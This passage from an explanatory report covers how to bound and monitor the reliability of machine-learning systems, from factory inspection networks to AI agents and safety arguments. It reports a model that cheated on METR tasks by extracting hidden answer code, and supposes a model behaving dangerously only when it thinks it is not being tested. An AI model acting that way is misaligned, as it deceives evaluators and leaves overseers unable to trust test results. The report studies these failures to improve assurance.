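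Later work showed that error can grow more slowly than the square of the run length T, or faster. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) limits the chance that the imitator departs from the expert anywhere in a run, instead of adding up errors step by step. Longer runs don't necessarily require more example runs if the expert is deterministic, the total cost of a run has a fixed cap, and training uses a suitable loss. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) considers actions such as motor torques, which an imitator never reproduces exactly. It proves that, for any smooth, deterministic imitator, the error in use can be exponentially larger in T than the error on the expert's data, even if the machine naturally damps small disturbances. This result doesn't always apply to more complex imitators,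 such as those that plan several actions at once.

An engineer certifying a network can avoid the question of how its errors compound by testing whole runs under the network's own control. Hertneck and colleagues did this with their chemical reactor, so their failure count included the effect of any compounding errors.

Predictions about people can also change the outcomes. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* examines hospital alerts that prompt treatment. If 40 of every 100 patients who trigger an alert would deteriorate without treatment, and treatment saves half of them, only 20 deteriorate. A monitor that compares alerts with outcomes would then count 80 of the 100 alerts as false, when only 60 were. More effective treatment would make the same model look worse. *From model failure to system harm* mentions a national Veterans Health Administration model whose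 alerts were correct less often over time. Such a decline could reflect a failing model, successful treatment or both.

### Inputs that someone chooses

An error level of 0.001 limits how often the network is wrong on random inputs, but someone who chooses the inputs can search for ones it gets wrong. Suppose one surface finish in a thousand makes the network pass cracked castings. A supplier who tries 1,000 random finishes on cracked castings has a 63 percent chance of finding such a finish, and can then use it on every casting. The supplier could do this without intending harm or even knowing about the cracks, by keeping whichever finish gets the fewest rejections.

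The union bound gives a rough limit on this. If someone draws N candidates from the tested distribution and picks one by any method, the chance that the network is wrong about it is at most Nε. For ε = 0.001, the bound is 10 percent for 100 candidates, but it reaches 100 percent for 1,000 and so provides no limit. The same applies to a program that generates designs and keeps the one the network scores highest, so a longer search can make the winning design less trustworthy. A smoothing certificate protects only against small changes to a particular photograph, and a new finish changes the photograph far more than that. The engineer can limit how many attempts a supplier gets, keep the network's scores private and have a person inspect whatever the search selects.

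### A model that recognises the test

Tests on random inputs can still give misleading results if the system detects that it is being tested. Conventional software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests and switched to cleaner settings. US regulators said in 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road.

Language models can pick up similar cues from the style of a test question. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model had an 83 percent chance of ranking a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, compared with 92 percent for people. The models could tell the difference when asked, but this result doesn't show that they behaved differently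 because of it.

If a model's behaviour depends on whether it takes a question for a test, its failure rate in the test can differ from its failure rate in use. Suppose it gives the dangerous welding advice only when it takes a question to be real, and it mistakes 1 percent of test questions for real ones. Its failure rate in the test is then a hundredth of its rate in use. After 2,995 questions without a failure, the engineer can claim a failure rate below 0.001 in the test, so the rate in use could be almost 10 percent. More test questions would lower that limit, but it would still depend on the factor of 100, which is a guess about the model.

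She can reduce the difference by drawing test questions from real conversations and leaving their format unchanged. She can also have people check a random sample of the answers repairers have already received. Those answers come from actual use, so the model has no separate test to recognise, but they may cause harm before anyone checks them.

### Monitoring in use

NIST (2026), the US standards institute, describes best practices and validated methods for monitoring deployed AI as still at an early stage. A major difficulty is that labels come late. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that fraud may be discovered only through a later chargeback, and a loan default only months after the lending decision.

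Some problems with inputs can be detected without labels. In Kopanitsa's hospitals, missing and late inputs gave warning before outcomes were available. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 radiology algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. Weekly counts showed that two algorithms had stopped running. One had stopped because somebody changed the description attached to a series of scans, so the scans no longer reached it. The clinic also raises an alert when a new scanner model appears or a measurement falls outside its previous range. A similar alert for unfamiliar supplier codes would have caught the factory's new castings on the first day.

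The engineer still needs labels to detect a change in the right answers. If inspectors label only the parts the network rejects, they will never find a crack it missed. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* raises this problem for X-rays that software reports as normal without a radiologist reading them, and suggests having radiologists report a random selection of them. The factory's inspectors should likewise label a random sample of all parts, without knowing which ones the network rejected.

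Checking the results every day again creates the problem of repeated looks, because each check is another chance for a false alarm. An ordinary test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, run separately on each day's labels, would raise at least one false alarm in 79 percent of 30-day months.

A sequential test avoids this problem. One version works like a series of bets that the network's error rate has risen from 0.001 to 0.011:

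1. Start with a fund of 1.
2. For each randomly chosen, labelled part, multiply the fund by 0.011/0.001 = 11 if the network was wrong, and by 0.989/0.999, or about 0.99, if it was right.
3. Raise an alarm if the fund ever reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for δ = 0.05.

If the error rate is still 0.001, the average multiplier is 0.001 × 11 + 0.999 × (0.989/0.999) = 1, so the bets make no profit on average. If the fund could reach 20 with probability above 5 percent, stopping there would yield an average of more than 1, which is impossible. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5 percent, however long the test runs. This is *Ville's inequality* (1939).

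Suppose inspectors label 100 random parts a day, which takes 50 minutes at 30 seconds each. If the test starts on the day the new castings arrive, the alarm comes after about 240 labelled parts on average, or two and a half days, usually at the second or third error. But if the test has already run for a month without a shift, the fund has typically shrunk to about a ten-billionth of its starting value, and recovering that loss delays the alarm by another two weeks.

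To prevent this, the engineer can start a new fund every morning and keep the old ones running. With a threshold of 20 × 365 = 7,300, the union bound guarantees at most a 5 percent chance that any of a year's funds raises a false alarm. The average delay is then about 600 labelled parts, or six days. In that time the network classifies 60,000 parts and makes about 660 errors, 600 more than without the shift. If the labels take a week to arrive, it makes another 770 errors before the alarm.

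Smaller shifts take much longer to detect. For a rise from 0.001 to 0.002, even funds designed for that change need about 23,600 labelled parts on average, which takes nearly eight months at 100 a day. The engineer can detect a shift sooner if she knows which parts to check. If inspectors check the first ten castings from any new supplier, they find ten errors within two and a half hours. She can then send that supplier's parts to the inspectors while the network continues to judge the rest.

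## From a bound on one component to the reliability of a system

A cracked part can reach a customer because the camera was out of focus, the network mistook the crack for a shadow, or the sorting arm dropped a rejected part into the wrong bin. Most of the bounds so far cover only the network, so the engineer needs a way to combine them with figures for the rest of the system.

### Many steps in a row

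Suppose a process has 100 steps, each step fails with probability 0.001, and a single failure spoils the result. By the union bound, the process fails with probability at most 10 percent. If the steps fail independently, the probability is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 percent. If they all fail on the same runs, it drops to 0.1 percent, but no form of dependence can raise it above 10 percent. An engineer who doesn't know how the failures are related can therefore use the union bound, which is only slightly too high if they are independent.

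Combining certificates for each step takes more tests than certifying the whole process directly. Suppose she wants to show with 95 percent confidence that the process fails at most once in 1,000 runs. If she divides both ε and δ equally among the 100 steps, each step has to meet ε = 0.00001 with δ = 0.0005. This takes about 760,000 error-free tests per step, or 76 million in all. Testing the whole process takes 2,995 error-free runs.

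If the steps do fail independently, 2,995 error-free tests of each step are also enough. She can combine the first test of every step into one imaginary run of the whole process, the second tests into another, and so on, for 2,995 successful runs. The chance that all of them succeed is the process's true success rate raised to the power 2,995, the same as if she had tested the whole process. But each test has to use the kind of input that the step receives in the real process, and a blurred photograph can affect every step after the camera. Real runs of the whole process include such effects automatically, so they are the better choice whenever they are practical.

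### AI agents on long tasks

An *AI agent* is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, such as writing code, running it and reading the error messages. It's hard to say where one step ends and the next begins, so researchers usually measure success on whole tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled professionals on a set of software tasks and then runs each agent about six times per task. It fits a curve to the agent's success rate against the human time, as described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The *50 percent time horizon* is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. It measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than the agent's working time, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

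*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes the simplest model of these results, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a human. Doubling the length of a task then squares the success rate, as it would if the task were a chain of independent steps. With a 50 percent horizon of T, the success rate on a task of length t is 0.5^(t/T). Setting this to 0.8 gives t = T × ln 0.8/ln 0.5, so the 80 percent horizon should be 0.322 times the 50 percent horizon.

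On METR's older task suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 289 minutes. Ord's model predicts an 80 percent horizon of 93 minutes, but the measured horizon was 27 minutes. The next table compares Ord's model with a curve of the type METR uses, drawn through the two measured points.

| Required success rate | Constant failure rate | METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | 289 minutes |
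| 80% | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 44 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 7 seconds |

An engineer who relied on the constant rate would give the agent 93-minute tasks and expect it to succeed on 80 percent of them. Under the second curve, it would succeed on about 66 percent.

The last row is an extrapolation in both columns. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, mostly very short ones, and a few broken tasks could change the result. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord discusses a third curve, the *Weibull distribution*, which lets the failure rate rise or fall with time. It fits almost as well as METR's curve but gives a 99 percent horizon only a twentieth as long. He concludes that horizons at this level are "deeply uncertain".

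The same post withdraws the constant failure rate. Gus Hamilton had found that for every model, the best-fitting Weibull curve had a failure rate that fell as tasks got longer. Ord took this to mean that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

A falling failure rate can also come from mixing easy and hard tasks, as Ord noted in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of ten hours. In the first hour, 28 percent of attempts fail. By the eleventh hour, almost all the surviving attempts are on easy tasks, and only 7 percent of them fail within the hour. The overall failure rate has fallen by three quarters even though the rate for each task never changed. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mix of tasks with constant failure rates can produce any curve of METR's type if the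 80 percent horizon is at most a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. Opus 4.5 meets this condition, because its 80 percent horizon is less than a tenth of its 50 percent horizon.

If each task has its own constant failure rate, running it four times is as risky as running a task of the same kind that is four times as long. The horizon for succeeding four times out of four should then be four times shorter than the horizon for a single run. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. This suggests that the chance of failing on a given task grows more than proportionally with its length, the opposite of what Ord concluded.

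The evidence for this is mixed. Zhao's comparison of runs from different batches rejects a constant or falling failure rate for all five of the most capable models in the older suite and for three out of five in the newer one. Using all runs but only tasks that people had actually timed, it does so for none of the ten most capable models. The paper is a single-author preprint for which AI tools did much of the mathematics, and its result depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks being the same at every length. Even if the result is right, the cause could be that agents accumulate errors as they work, or that longer tasks are harder per minute. Telling these apart would require testing the same task at several lengths. Until someone does, an engineer can't safely predict an agent's success on long tasks from its success on short ones, or the reverse.

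### The latest horizons

METR warns that its current suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The measured horizon can also depend heavily on what counts as success. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its 50 percent horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those runs, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. The 95 percent interval for the 71-hour figure ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

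The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis, so the trend is more trustworthy than any one model's horizon. The trend still needs careful interpretation, because multiplying human time by the same factor doesn't always increase difficulty by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

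METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful.

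OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. If the agents failed at a constant rate per hour of work, they would complete about 21 percent of the longer tasks, the square of 0.46, because those tasks are twice as long. A mix of easy and hard work could explain the difference, since the success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for writing code to run finished models.

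These rates are far below what the benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the 80 percent horizon on real internal tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. This is one commentator's reading, but METR also cautions that its tasks are cleaner than most real work. A factory that wants an agent to write its maintenance schedules should therefore measure the agent's success on that task.

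### Two checkers with the same blind spot

A second check can make a system more reliable than any of its components. Suppose two networks each miss 1 percent of defective parts, and the factory rejects a part if either network flags it. A defective part gets through only if both networks miss it. This happens to 0.01 percent of defective parts if their errors are independent, but if the networks always miss the same parts, the figure stays at 1 percent.

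Even slight dependence matters. If each network misses a fraction p of defects and the correlation between their errors is r, both miss a fraction

p² + r × p(1 − p).

With p = 0.01, a correlation of only 0.01 doubles the rate of joint misses to 0.02 percent, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to 0.11 percent, eleven times the rate for independent errors. Nearly all of the benefit of a second network therefore depends on independence, which hardly changed the answer for a chain of steps. To confirm the 0.01 percent directly with 95 percent confidence, the engineer would need to test about 30,000 defective parts and find that none got past both networks. Rejecting a part when either network flags it can also nearly double the number of sound parts the factory throws away.

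*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) measured this effect in the experiment mentioned earlier, with 27 versions of a program. Even the worst version failed on less than 1 percent of the million inputs. If the versions had failed independently, at least two would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed at once.

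Language models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. Replacing a checker with a more accurate one can therefore reduce its error rate while making its errors less independent of those of other components.

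Shared errors matter when one model grades another. Suppose the grader would itself get half of the model's missed questions wrong, and the two give the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time when both are wrong. The grader then approves 3 of every 10 errors. These will tend to be errors that other models would make too, so a second grader may catch few of them.

Retrying has the same weakness. If an agent had an independent 50 percent chance on every attempt, at least one of three attempts would succeed 87.5 percent of the time. But on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It will probably fail on about a third of these tasks however often it retries. Across METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that all runs had the same result in 83 percent of sets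 of repeated runs, compared with about 60 percent under a model that treats runs as independent.

The engineer can reduce shared errors by choosing a second check that uses different evidence. An ultrasonic scanner doesn't depend on the lighting or on the network's training photographs, so an oil stain that hides a crack from the camera may not hide it from the scanner. The scanner and the network could still share other weaknesses, such as missing very small cracks. The system's reliability depends on how often the scanner misses defects that the network also missed, so she should measure the scanner's miss rate on those defects.

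### A safety argument for the whole system

Engineers who need a regulator's approval usually write a *safety argument*, also called an assurance case, which links a claim about the system to the evidence for it through a series of smaller claims. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, developed one for systems that contain neural networks, with probabilities at each level. Their case studies include a simulated underwater vehicle and a real ground vehicle. The argument starts at the top:

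1. Decide how much risk the whole system may carry, for example no more than the human or conventional system it replaces.
2. Go through each function and ask how it could go wrong and what would follow.
3. Draw a *fault tree*, which traces an accident back to the combinations of component failures that could cause it.
4. Use the tree to work out how often each component may fail.
5. Estimate how often the network misclassifies a random input in use, and compare this with its allowance.

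A fault tree has two kinds of junction. At an "or", any one of several failures is enough to cause the event above, so the engineer can add their probabilities. At an "and", all of the failures have to happen to cause the event, so the engineer multiplies their probabilities.

Suppose a dangerously cracked brake part can leave the factory in two ways. First, the network and the load test can both miss the crack. If one part in 1,000 has such a crack, the network misses 1 percent of these parts, and the load test misses 1 percent of those that the network passes, the probability is 10^−7 per part. Second, the network can reject the part, but the sorting arm can put it in the wrong bin. If this happens to one rejected part in 10,000, the probability is also about 10^−7 per part. The total is about 2 × 10^−7, or one dangerous part every 500 days.

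The addition never underestimates the risk, even if the two routes are dependent, but the multiplication is correct only if the load test's 1 percent applies to the parts that the network missed. If the engineer measured that figure on all cracked parts, and the two checks have an error correlation of 0.1, the factory ships a dangerous part about every 12 weeks. A reviewer should therefore check the "and" junctions first.

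For the fifth step, Dong and colleagues divide the possible inputs into small regions. They estimate how often inputs from each region occur in use and how often the network errs within it, then add up the products:

misclassification probability = Σ (share of inputs in the region × error rate in the region).

Suppose 90 percent of parts are clean, with an error rate of 0.0001, 9 percent are oily, with a rate of 0.005, and 1 percent come from the old mould, with a rate of 0.05. The overall error rate is 0.00104, and nearly half of it comes from the old mould. If a leaking pump raises the oily share to 30 percent and the clean share falls to 69 percent, the engineer can reweight the regions to get a new overall rate of 0.0021.

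Three regions are easy to sample, but dividing photographs into regions small enough for this method produces far too many to sample. Dong and colleagues reduce the labelling by assuming that inputs with different correct labels are at least some distance apart, so that all the points in a small enough region share one label. They can then test the network at many random points around a labelled example without asking a person to label each one. The regions would have to be smaller than the change made by a hairline crack, as a smoothing radius would. The frequencies are also estimates, and they go out of date whenever the factory's production changes.

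The method could also help justify the prior claim in the conservative Bayesian calculation for driverless cars. Dong and colleagues suggest basing that claim on evidence about the car's components. The road test would then check a figure engineers derived from the parts, but any wrong assumption about how the parts fail together would carry over into the prior.

### Proving safety relative to a model of the world

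A fault tree includes only the accidents that somebody thought of, which is a serious limitation for an AI system that can take many kinds of action. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a framework for limiting the harm that a whole AI system can do. It has three parts:

- a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world;
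- a *safety specification*, a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct. The proof can be of a probability, such as a chance of harm below one in a million.

The reactor controller described earlier is a small example. Its world model was a set of equations for the reactor, its specification was the limits the reactor had to stay within, and its verification combined a proof with a statistical test. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to extend this approach to much more capable AI systems, partly by using AI to help write the models and proofs.

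*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers many world models at once, because nobody can be sure that a particular one is right. A program gives each candidate model a prior probability and updates it as data arrive. Before the AI acts, the program calculates the chance of harm under every candidate that is still plausible, and blocks the action if any of these chances is too high.

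The program can use *Ville's inequality*, which limited the false alarms of the daily bets, to decide which candidates are still plausible. If a candidate is true, its prior probability divided by its current probability behaves like the fund in a fair bet, so the probability that this ratio ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. Suppose the true candidate has a prior of 0.01 and δ = 0.05. Then, with at least 95 percent probability, its current probability never falls below 0.0005, however long the system runs. In that case, if the program considers every candidate above that level, the worst case it calculates is at least as bad as the truth. But up to 2,000 candidates can be above that level at once, and any one of them that predicts a disaster will block the action. A guardrail this cautious could leave the AI unable to do much until the data have ruled out the alarming candidates.

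The obvious objection is that this replaces doubt about the AI system with doubt about the world model. If the true model isn't among the candidates, its prior probability is zero and the guarantee no longer holds. Very small bounds are especially hard to defend because, as with distribution shift, any error in the model's probability for the harmful event adds to the bound. A proven bound of 10^−9 is therefore of little use unless that error is also about 10^−9 or smaller.

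Supporters reply that every safety argument assumes something about the world, and that an explicit model lets other people inspect and test the assumption. The model can also allow a range of possibilities, and the proof holds as long as the real behaviour is within that range. A model of a furnace might let the strength of the alloy vary by 10 percent, and the proof would cover any batch within those limits. This reply is convincing for a furnace, where engineers know the physics and can measure how much the alloy varies, but much less convincing for an AI system that advises millions of people. Nobody has a model of how people respond that is both broad enough to be safe and narrow enough to permit useful advice.

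### When the argument itself may be wrong

A calculated probability of failure assumes that the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that for very unlikely disasters, the chance of a mistake in the argument can matter far more than the number it produces. They split the probability into two cases:

P(failure) = P(failure if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(failure if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

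Suppose a safety argument puts a system's probability of failure at 10^−9. A reviewer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that the system would then fail with probability 10^−3. The case where the argument is sound contributes about 10^−9 to the overall probability of failure, and the case where it is flawed contributes 0.01 × 10^−3, or 10^−5. The reviewer should therefore put the probability of failure at about 10^−5, 10,000 times the claimed figure. Lowering the claimed figure to 10^−12 would make no practical difference to this estimate.

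A possible flaw in the argument affects modest claims much less. If the engineer claims an error rate of 0.001, and the rate would be 0.05 if her argument were flawed, a 1 percent chance of a flaw raises her estimate only to about 0.0015.

Serious flaws can survive expert review. In 1954, the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected the Castle Bravo test to release about 6 megatons of energy, but it released 15. They had wrongly assumed that one form of the lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. No margin for random error in their calculation would have covered the difference, because the mistake was in the physics.

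The probability δ of a misleading sample doesn't include the chance of a flaw either. Blohm and colleagues' robustness guarantees, for example, failed about eight times as often as δ allowed. A reviewer could estimate the chance of a flaw from failure records like this one, but the estimate would still be a judgement.

A second argument for the same conclusion helps if it doesn't share the first one's assumptions. If each has a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw and the flaws are independent, both are flawed with probability 10^−4, and the estimate in the example falls to about 10^−7. But two arguments that use the same test data or the same world model can both be wrong for the same reason, so their flaws can't be assumed to be independent.

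The engineer can also reduce the other factor, the failure rate if the argument is wrong. Suppose a physical safeguard, such as a brake that still works when one component cracks, would keep the probability of an accident to 10^−6 even if all her beliefs about the network were wrong. The case where the argument is wrong then contributes only 10^−8. She can get that improvement without knowing whether the argument has a flaw.
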